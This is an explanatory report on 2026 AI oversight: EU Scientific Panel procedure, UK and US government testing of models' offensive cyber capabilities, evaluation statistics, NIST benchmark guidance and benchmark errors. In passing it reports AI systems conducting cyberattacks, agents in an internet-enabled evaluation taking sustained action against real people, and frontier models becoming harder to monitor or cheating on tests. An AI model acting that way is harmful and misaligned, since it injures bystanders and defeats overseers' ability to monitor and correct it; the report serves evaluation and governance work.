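| 9 October | 85 | The EU's Scientific Panel holds its special meeting |
| 6 November | 113 | The Commission sends OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about incidents |

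The Commission could not yet compel answers in the first two weeks, but the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, still complained to Soares that Europe's response had been "silence".

One set of the August requests covered safety, security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than thirty companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data. The incident wasn't the main subject of the requests. Citing Politico, reporter.gr's *Βρυξέλλες* describes a draft agenda that includes the AI Board's briefing.

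Reports differ on when the Commission first asked about the incidents themselves. On the day of the Panel's special meeting, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems. A few days later, Euronews linked the requests to two incidents from the summer and reported that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Commission asked the specific questions on 6 November, after a more general first round. Her account is probably the most reliable. The subjects she had listed in October (security, external evaluation and monitoring) match the August requests almost exactly, so the October reports may have treated those requests as a response to the incidents.

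Virkkunen convened the 9 October meeting herself, according to Punto Informatico. In her speech, she mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission has published the meeting's subjects and disclosed that the Panel later contributed questions to the AI Office's requests. One subject, whether people can still monitor what models do, seems to have carried over into those requests, because the Commission has also asked the two companies about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

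The Commission has not said whether the Panel voted, whether its members disagreed, or whether anyone proposed an alert. It is also unclear whether the Panel used the one-third rule. The Commission's wording suggests instead that the AI Office was writing to the companies anyway and took suggestions from the Panel. That would be quicker, but the rules that give a rapporteur access to the answers are written for requests the Panel initiates. If the Panel only contributed questions, its members may depend on the AI Office to share the answers.

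At the November meeting, the AI Office told Panel members which of its priorities needed their scientific input and invited them to propose other topics. They discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, chemical and biological threats, and loss of control. This standing programme should make the Panel less dependent on emergencies for its agenda.

The law didn't require an 85-day wait. Members could have begun preparing an alert on 17 July, but they had reasons not to. The Panel was new, and the AI Office already knew about the incident, which had been in the news. An alert is most useful for a danger that officials haven't noticed. But even a redundant alert would have forced the AI Office to decide within two weeks whether to act or close the matter. Forcing that decision would have been useful in August, once the Commission could compel answers. The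 UN's panel, which can't compel anyone, published its assessment 18 days before the EU's panel held its special meeting.

### Agreements in the United Kingdom and the United States

In the United Kingdom and the United States, review has mostly begun with an agreement between a developer and a government evaluator. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Such agreements let the evaluator start work without waiting for a model to reach a threshold, an accident to happen or a body to vote.

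When a developer shares a model voluntarily, the review can be very fast. The UK AI Security Institute published its tests of Mythos's cyber capabilities within six days, and the British government followed with a letter to business leaders. But as Farrell points out, this depends on the goodwill of developers. A company can decline to share a model, or share it too late for the results to affect its release. Farrell recommends combining British technical expertise with the EU's legal powers. That seems right, because the British institute got the model but couldn't have insisted on it, and the EU waited months despite having a law.

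In the United States, pressure for compulsory scrutiny grew in the second half of 2026. In July, federal lawmakers were proposing that developers include a way to shut down their models in an emergency. By November, according to Virkkunen, several states were investigating. State investigators don't usually need a company's agreement to begin.

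## How government evaluators test a capability and report it

Once a developer agrees to share a model, a government evaluator must find out which version it is getting, choose tasks, draw out the model's best performance, score the attempts and decide what to publish. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) went through these steps in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it started a programme of more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Some people thought the company was exaggerating, so an independent test was useful.

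### Access and the version supplied

AISI, part of the British government's science and technology department, and its American counterpart, CAISI, get models through voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced new agreements and said CAISI had renegotiated the older ones to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the US government's AI Action Plan. The terms of testing can therefore change with an administration's policy.

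By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. ExecutiveGov reports that developers often supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards. A public model may refuse to help with a cyberattack, and evaluators then couldn't tell whether it was able to carry one out. Testing the version with fewer safeguards measures what the model can do, but an ordinary user would probably get much less out of the public version.

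Models also change during development, and a checkpoint is a version saved at one point in that process. AISI tested one checkpoint of Mythos Preview in April, later received a newer one, and published results for the newer one in May. Neither report states how long AISI had access, the terms of the agreement, or whether Anthropic saw a draft. METR was more open when it assessed Anthropic's research, because it disclosed the company's redactions.

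### Tasks, effort and scoring

The institute started with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. These are easy to score because the model either retrieves the text or doesn't. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Each challenge tests a few skills in isolation, but a real attack combines many, so AISI also uses simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take people an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of its 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

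These scores depend on how many tokens the evaluators let the model use. They allowed up to 50 million for each of the harder challenges and up to 100 million for each attempt at a range. Mythos Preview kept improving up to the 100 million limit, and AISI expects a higher limit would have improved its results further. A panel comparing two models should check that both had the same token limit.

The model did not finish the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. AISI warned against concluding from this that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network.

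AISI's main conclusion was also narrow. It found that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given access to them. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. AISI had never claimed that such a model would cause a catastrophe, so its findings are not contradicted by the sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks and was released without causing one.

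### How little ten attempts settle

Suppose a model has a fixed chance *p* of finishing a range and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* attempts is then

P(k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. An exact 95% interval contains the values of *p* that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. For 3 successes in 10, the lower end is the *p* at which three or more successes would have only a 2.5% chance, which is about 7%. The upper end is the *p* at which three or fewer would have a 2.5% chance, about 65%.

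| Model | Range | Finished | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview (April) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint, May) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint, May) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones overlap widely, so the model may not have improved on this range. If the two versions were equally good, their nine successes in twenty attempts would split at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. The stronger evidence of improvement is that the newer version finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one never did.

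The intervals for Opus 4.6 and the April version of Mythos Preview also overlap. The average number of steps is more informative for comparing them than the number of finished attacks, because each attempt contributes a score from 0 to 32 instead of a yes or no. The institute would need roughly a hundred attempts to estimate a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points.

But evaluators don't need the success rate to show that a model can finish the attack under the test's conditions. One success is enough, provided that someone has checked that the model didn't cheat. Ten failures in a row don't prove that the model can't finish it, because its true success rate could still be as high as 31%.

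An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Ten attempts give a 97% chance at a success rate of 30%, and about an even chance at 7%, the bottom of the interval. These figures are probably too high for a defended network, where a failed attempt may alert defenders, who then make the next one harder. Still, a government can decide whether to warn companies without knowing if the rate is 20% or 60%.

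### A trend revised, then overtaken

The institute also tracks an 80% time horizon for cyber tasks. It calculates this from a separate set of smaller tasks, because two ranges are too few to fit a curve. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow almost threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second.

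Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concluded that it was too early to tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

The institute had good reasons for not giving a new figure. Only six of its tasks take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. To estimate a horizon, evaluators need to see where a model starts to fail. If it rarely fails, the horizon could be almost any length beyond the longest task.

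AISI had already made the tasks harder by capping each at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The cap makes models comparable over time, but it understates what the newest ones can do, since they benefit most from extra tokens.

The human times are also uncertain, because the institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. When it recalculated the February trend leaving out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that the trend doesn't depend much on any single model, but the check wouldn't reveal a problem with the tasks, such as experts overestimating how long the hardest ones take.

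Readers also can't tell how much of the drop in doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 came from new models. The May report doesn't give the period the November estimate covers, and a later starting point can shorten the estimate by itself, as it does in METR's data.

Even so, advisory panels could learn from this way of reporting. The institute printed its old estimates next to the results that made them outdated, and it explained what a horizon means. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon, for example, was 16 minutes under the stated token limit, and only for tasks similar to those in the set. The institute's advice also didn't depend on the doubling time, which it was unsure about, because companies should install security updates and control access to their systems whether the horizon doubles in eight months or four.

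The reporting could still have been better. The February estimate was internal, and the May report presented it only alongside the models that had already exceeded it. AISI gave uncertainty bands for the time horizons but not for the share of attacks that models finished, even though journalists were likely to repeat that figure.

### The test that should have lasted through 2026

An evaluator needs to know the pace of progress to decide how hard to make its next test. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used it. The prediction underestimated the pace of progress, as the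 November and February estimates had.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra finished all 11 that ran to the end. The exact confidence intervals for their success rates have lower bounds of 74% and 72%, so about a dozen attempts were enough to rule out a low success rate. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never finished. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so a hundred such runs would cost about $17,000. Money is therefore probably not the main reason evaluators run so few attempts, at least with this model.

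Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, by AISI's own account, a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. The network they beat was therefore easier than the one AISI had designed. Yet AISI also said its findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), so the models may well be capable of more than they did in the test. The next version will test models from one starting position outside the network and one inside it.

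The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, helped with the design. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*). He still urged organisations to strengthen their defences, because the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

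AISI ran these tests without internet access. Earlier in the year, it had given agents internet access in a cyber evaluation to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people. AISI reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume, with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of tests. These precautions seem necessary, but an agent tested without the internet lacks a tool that many attackers would give it.

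### When a government blocks access

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AISI until American authorities had tested them. Politico reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, saying that only American organisations had access to it.

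In July the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that allies might cut off Britain's access to important technologies.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, replied to concerns about Mythos 5.1 in a letter to a parliamentary committee, writing that the institute still tested models representing "industry-wide capability jumps" and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). That is a reasonable defence of the institute's work on trends, which doesn't require testing every model, but it doesn't help an official who needs advice on Mythos 5.1 itself.

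The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that month that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added, in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

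In a letter on 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough or the government was considering statutory requirements (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). AISI, which isn't seeking to impose requirements itself, proposes working with developers on good practice that could later become formal standards (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026).

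A law would strengthen the institute's position with a reluctant company. It would help less with a reluctant foreign government, as the EU's wait for Mythos showed, and Britain has no major AI developer of its own.

Evaluators can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download their parameters. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An evaluator that loses access to the newest closed models could therefore still learn roughly what those models can do, but several months late.

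### One version, tested in private

A pre-release test covers only one version of a model, and the developer may already be working on the next. AISI acknowledged in May that its estimates can change considerably with later versions of the same model. Panels that rely on such a report should ask which checkpoint the evaluators tested and whether the developer has changed the model since. CAISI's agreements help because they also allow tests after release.

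Testing just before release may also be too late for some risks. AISI wrote in October that risks were emerging earlier, while developers were still building their models. Outside evaluators who work within a company, as METR's did at Anthropic, could notice these risks sooner. But Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November that developers still do much of the testing themselves.

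Government results are also hard for outsiders to check, because they usually have neither the model without its safeguards nor the full set of tasks. Evaluators have good reason to keep tasks private, since a model that saw the questions in training can score well without having the skill. In October, Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, published results from DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with CAISI (by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence). Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that they had made sure models had never seen the questions (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Keeping the questions private also prevents independent chemists from looking for bad ones.

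The British and American evaluators could check each other's work without publishing anything dangerous. If a developer gave both of them the same checkpoint, each could run the other's private tasks and publish the number of successes. If each made ten attempts, together they would also have twice as much data as either would alone.

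## How an evaluation method is agreed, corrected and withdrawn

Two evaluators can combine their results only if they ran and scored their tests in the same way. In 2026, government bodies tried to define a common method, mostly through voluntary guidance. That year, four well-known tests turned out to need correcting or lost the support of organisations that had relied on them.

### The American draft on benchmarks

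On 30 January 2026 CAISI published a first draft of NIST AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark evaluations. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and in an automated evaluation software marks the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at companies that build, use or test AI models. It follows an evaluation from start to finish:

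1. Decide what the evaluation is for, define what it should measure, and choose benchmarks that measure it.
2. Design the protocol (prompts, settings and scoring), write the code, run the test and look for errors.
3. Analyse the results with their uncertainty, share enough detail for others to check them, and claim no more than they support.

CAISI labelled some practices "emerging", such as releasing full transcripts of what an agent did, and asked commenters which practices were already established. A panel could use this distinction when it reads a test report. An evaluator who skips an established practice should have to explain why, but it is too early to expect everyone to follow the emerging practices.

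CAISI did not plan to publish the comments it received, so outsiders have to rely on letters that commenters post themselves to learn who asked for what. A group of Princeton researchers and a coalition of civil rights organisations both posted theirs.

### Reliability and discrimination

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) said evaluators paid too much attention to accuracy, the share of tasks a model gets right, and asked for reliability to become a separate objective. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, giving agents each task five times. The same agent often succeeded at a task on one attempt and failed on the next.

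Two agents can both score 70% on a test even if one always completes the same 70% of the tasks and the other has a 70% chance on every task each time it tries. If each agent tries every task five times, the first will succeed all five times on 70% of the tasks, but the second will do so on only about 17% (0.7^5). A company could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it couldn't predict when the second would fail.

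The researchers also want evaluators to reword instructions, simulate technical faults, ask agents how confident they are, and record how much damage a failure does. They found that accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. They call these findings preliminary, and the newest models they tested are now about a year old. Their proposal would be expensive, because five runs cost five times as much as one and every rewording adds more. The cost seems justified for an agent that will work unsupervised, since a single run can't distinguish the two agents in the example.

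The other letter, *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), came from 18 organisations, including the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA). Before writing it, NFHA tried out the draft guidance by testing whether language models that recommend houses to buyers steered them by race. It concluded that the most important decisions come in the first step, when evaluators choose what to measure. They could follow every later step perfectly and still use a benchmark that can't detect discrimination.

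The coalition wants evaluators to look for disparate treatment, in which a model answers identical requests differently for people in different protected groups, and disparate impact, in which outcomes are worse for one group. It also asked NIST to put resources into new benchmarks for housing, lending, employment and similar fields. Several of its proposals would "require" something of evaluators, but the guidance is voluntary and can't impose requirements.

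The alliance scored the answers automatically, but people who checked the raw data by hand found invented answers and faulty prompts that the scoring had missed. The alliance also warned that a test can stop working when a supplier withdraws the model that marks the answers.

Princeton's proposal would be easier to adopt because evaluators could rerun many of their existing benchmarks. The coalition's objection is more fundamental because repeating a test, however often, won't reveal discrimination that its questions don't cover.

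### Drafts without a final version

NIST does not seem to have published a final version of AI 800-2 by the start of December 2026, eight months after comments closed.

The earlier AI 800-1, on how developers should manage the risk that people deliberately misuse their models, has been in draft longer. NIST released a first draft on 26 July 2024. According to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a second draft was open for comment until 15 March 2025. There is no sign of a final version either, although CAISI still listed AI 800-1 as a reference in its benchmark draft. The US AI Safety Institute, which wrote AI 800-1, became CAISI later in 2025, and the reorganisation may partly explain the delay.

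Evaluators can follow a draft, but a public agency would find it hard to write one into a contract, because NIST might still change the text.

CAISI has also started on tests of uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. It released a draft in November 2026, with 90 days for comment, compared with 60 for the benchmark draft. The title, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), uses "SI" because an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). The draft is numbered SP 2400-801, so anyone looking for successors to the "AI 800" documents may have to search under other names.

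Guidance on uplift would help because people use the word loosely. Scale AI's researchers wanted their chemistry benchmark, DualChem, to show how much a novice gains from using a model. FedScoop reports that the roughly 30 models they tested were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. But these scores measure how accurately models answer questions. To measure uplift directly, an evaluator would have to compare people who use a model with people who have only, say, internet search.

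NIST also took comments from August to October on a broader framework that organisations can use to design their own assessments of AI systems. According to NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), the agency may release those comments, and its staff may use AI to summarise them. Some of NIST's work on testing may eventually contribute to formal standards. In 2025 NIST published an outline for a "zero draft" on AI testing, an early text meant to fit with existing and future ISO/IEC standards.

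### These questions, or questions like these

In February 2026, three weeks after the benchmark draft, NIST published AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of benchmark scores. AI 800-3 explains that a score can measure two things. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test. Generalized accuracy, which panels usually want to know, is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

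Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and that it always passes or always fails any given question. If the evaluator repeats the test, the score will be 70 every time, so there is no doubt about the model's benchmark accuracy. But someone else could have written 100 other questions on the same subject, and the model might have answered 65 or 76 of those correctly. The standard error, which is the typical size of such chance differences, is

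√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046

or about 4.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 61% to 79%.

Repeating the test helps only if the model's answers vary. For *n* questions and *r* runs of each,

SE² = B/n + W/(n·r)

where SE is the standard error, B measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, and W measures how much its results vary when it tries the same question again. For benchmark accuracy the first term disappears because the questions are fixed. The table applies the formula to two models that both average 70% on 100 questions.

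| Standard error, in percentage points | Always passes or always fails each question | Has a 70% chance on every question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy, 1 run | 0 | 4.6 |
| Benchmark accuracy, 10 runs | 0 | 1.4 |
| Generalized accuracy, 1 run | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Generalized accuracy, 10 runs | 4.6 | 1.4 |

For the consistent model, only more questions make the estimate of generalized accuracy more precise, and halving the error takes four times as many. All these figures assume that the questions are a random sample of the subject. In practice, experts write them, and if the experts overlook the same parts of the subject, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

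The choice between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy affects which model looks better. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Two advisers could therefore draw different conclusions from the same results without either making a mistake.

NIST proposes that evaluators use generalized linear mixed models, a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In a simple version,

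ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where *p* is the chance that a particular model answers a particular question correctly. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The evaluator estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. The method treats the difficulties as draws from a bell curve, and that assumption is what allows conclusions about questions outside the test.

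NIST tried this method on 22 models and three benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages but had narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on additional assumptions, some of which evaluators can check using the method.

The method also shows which questions are hard, which can expose bad ones. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for models. Either different questions are hard for models and people, or some of the labels were wrong.

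It can also separate the two kinds of 70% agent in the Princeton example. Models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about reading tables and one about logical fallacies, but their answers to any one question were more consistent in the table set. So six weeks before the Princeton researchers sent their letter, NIST had published a way to measure part of what they asked for.

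### What the government institutes agreed

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, shared guidance for third-party evaluators. The network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is made up of government AI institutes from the EU and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and Kenya.

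The members agreed on several points that evaluators often get wrong:

- Evaluators should score every model's answers in the same way. They may use different prompts for different models if they want to find out the best each can do.
- They should not adjust prompts or settings on the questions they use for the final score.
- If a model marks the answers, people should check a representative sample of its marks.
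- Evaluators should keep full logs, report uncertainty, and look for signs that a model cheated or recognised that it was being tested.

The second point makes the final score less precise for small benchmarks. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions to adjust the test and keeping 20–30% for the final score. For a benchmark of 100 questions, that leaves about 25. If a model gets 70% of those right, the standard error of that score as an estimate of its performance on similar questions is about 9 percentage points, twice what it would be with all 100. The network notes in a footnote that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more.

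The guidance is much narrower than the network's name suggests. It leaves out uplift studies, red-team tests (in which people try to get around a model's safeguards) and propensity tests (of how a model tends to behave when it has a choice). It mostly refers readers to other documents for the special problems of testing agents. These kinds of testing matter most for the incidents of summer 2026.

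The network also excluded the interpretation of results, which advisory panels need most. Governments would probably find it harder to agree on interpretation, because they would have to decide what level of performance is worrying.

For agents, it relies partly on NIST's AI 800-2, and it links to the January draft. Ten governments and institutions have therefore agreed on guidance that depends in part on an American text that NIST can still change. That was probably better than waiting for the final version.

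### Errors in the tests

A faulty benchmark can give a misleading score even when evaluators follow all this advice. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real problems from software projects and runs tests to check whether its solution works. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 by having programmers screen the problems. On 23 February 2026, the company published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

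The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Frontier models had also been trained on some of the benchmark's problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems audited, which the auditors chose because they were the most likely to be faulty. Those problems were 27.6% of the benchmark's 500, so the audit found at least 82 faulty ones, or about 16% of the total. If the faulty tests rejected every solution except the original programmers' own, even a perfect programmer would usually score no more than about 84%. A model that scored much higher would have needed luck or a memory of the original solutions from its training. Nobody can tell from the score alone how much faulty tests lowered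 it and how much leaked problems raised it.

In July OpenAI also withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, a newer coding benchmark. A panel that had followed the company's advice would have had to drop two tests in about five months.

Keeping questions secret reduces the risk of leaks but doesn't prevent mistakes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps most of its FrontierMath problems unpublished. In June 2026 it released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest level, Tier 4, shrank from 50 problems to 43, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

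In March, METR published a correction to its time horizons in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The mistake was in the analysis, not the tasks. Analysis errors are easier to fix than bad questions because an evaluator that kept its data can recalculate old results without retesting the models. When the questions change, old and new scores are no longer directly comparable. The network therefore advises evaluators to number each version of a test and change the first digit when they alter its design significantly.

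Errors in a benchmark can also distort some measures more than others. Princeton University researchers found grading mistakes in one that simulates customer service. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the researchers used only tasks they had verified, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures.

### From 5% to saturation in 14 months

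A sound benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

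The difference between the two versions of the test can explain only a small part of the rise. A score of about 5% on the original 50 problems means two or three correct answers, and three would be only 7% of the corrected 43. Wrong answer keys may have lowered the early models' scores by a few more points, but hardly enough to explain a rise of more than 90 points.

Standards organisations such as ISO usually review a published standard every five years. That is long enough for four successive benchmarks as short-lived as Tier 4. A standard that named a specific benchmark might refer to a saturated test for most of its life. NIST avoids this in AI 800-2 by describing how to choose and run a benchmark. The network tells evaluators of frontier models to check whether a benchmark is saturated before choosing it.

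In May 2026, METR's time horizon measurements reached 16 hours, the limit of what its tasks could reliably measure. METR kept publishing the chart and marked where readers should stop trusting it, which preserved the useful part of the method. Until its November update, however, METR could show that a model had reached the limit but not how far above it the model was.

### Who can retire a test

Nobody has general authority to retire a benchmark. In 2026, maintainers made some of the decisions to retire benchmarks, and organisations that only used the benchmarks made others.

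| Test | Who acted | What they did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, which helped create it and whose models it scores | Said in February that it was no longer a good measure |
| SWE-bench Verified | Epoch AI, which reviews benchmarks | Rated it "Flawed" in September |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI, whose models it scores | Retracted its support in July |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, which maintains it | Corrected it in June and declared Tier 4 saturated in September |
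| Time horizon | METR, which created it | Corrected the analysis in March, warned of the 16-hour limit in May and added longer tasks in November |

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, because a developer can benefit from discrediting a test its competitors do well on. Its audit is still useful evidence, since the problems in SWE-bench Verified are public and others can check them. OpenAI couldn't stop anyone from quoting new scores, and Epoch's rating came more than six months after the audit.

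Companies that rank models make these decisions more often. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the company's current index and 14 others as "legacy evaluations". Four of the nine are newer versions of tests on the legacy list or selections from them. GPQA Diamond, which NIST used in February to demonstrate its statistical methods, is also on the legacy list. A company can drop a test from its index as soon as the test stops being useful, but it is accountable only to its customers when it decides which abilities count.

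For a formal standard, there is a committee that can confirm, revise or withdraw it. That is much slower, but everyone knows who decides.

NIST has also begun running tests itself. On 27 July 2026 it launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, which tests models on data their developers have never seen. Researchers can contribute datasets to see how leading models perform on them, and developers can submit models to see how they compare. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that the first tests are for models that work with images as well as text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

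NIST can presumably replace a dataset that is no longer useful in its own programme without outside approval. But participation is voluntary, and the programme will grow in four phases, starting with only a few outside models and tasks. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has warned against treating early results as predictions of how models will perform in all real-world uses.

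In the EU, the AI Office may come closest to having the authority to reject a test. Developers that sign the code of practice for general-purpose models must show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible. The AI Office could reasonably refuse results from a benchmark with known faults, and the Scientific Panel could identify those benchmarks. A developer could still cite those results in its advertising, but would need better evidence for the AI Office.

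## How a formal standard is drafted and voted

Every formal standard belongs to a committee, and written rules set what that committee may do at each stage, whereas nobody has general authority over a benchmark. SC 42, the international AI committee, follows the ISO/IEC directives (2026), and its European counterpart, JTC 21, follows CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026). In both systems someone proposes a standard, experts write it, outsiders comment and countries vote. The main differences are the majorities required and the influence of the European Commission.

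### Proposal and working draft

A proposal for a new SC 42 standard has to come from a national standards body, a committee or its secretariat, a partner organisation with the right status, or the leadership of ISO or IEC, so a company can't submit one directly. It must name a project leader and include at least an outline of the text. The committee then votes on it, usually over 12 weeks.

At this stage, only the votes of participating members count, meaning the countries that take an active part in the committee. Two-thirds of those voting must be in favour, and at least four of them must also promise experts, or at least five if the committee has more than 16 participating members. A proposal that wins the vote can still fail if too few countries promise experts, although the proposer can ask for four more weeks to find volunteers.

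A committee can also register a preliminary item for a subject that isn't ready, such as an emerging technology. If the item doesn't become an approved proposal within 24 months, it is removed from the programme. A new way of testing AI agents could start as a preliminary item.

A working group then writes the working draft. Its experts act in a personal capacity and may agree to something their country later votes against. To reduce that risk, CEN and CENELEC advise their experts to know their country's position. Neither system sets a separate time limit for this stage.

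### Comments and consensus

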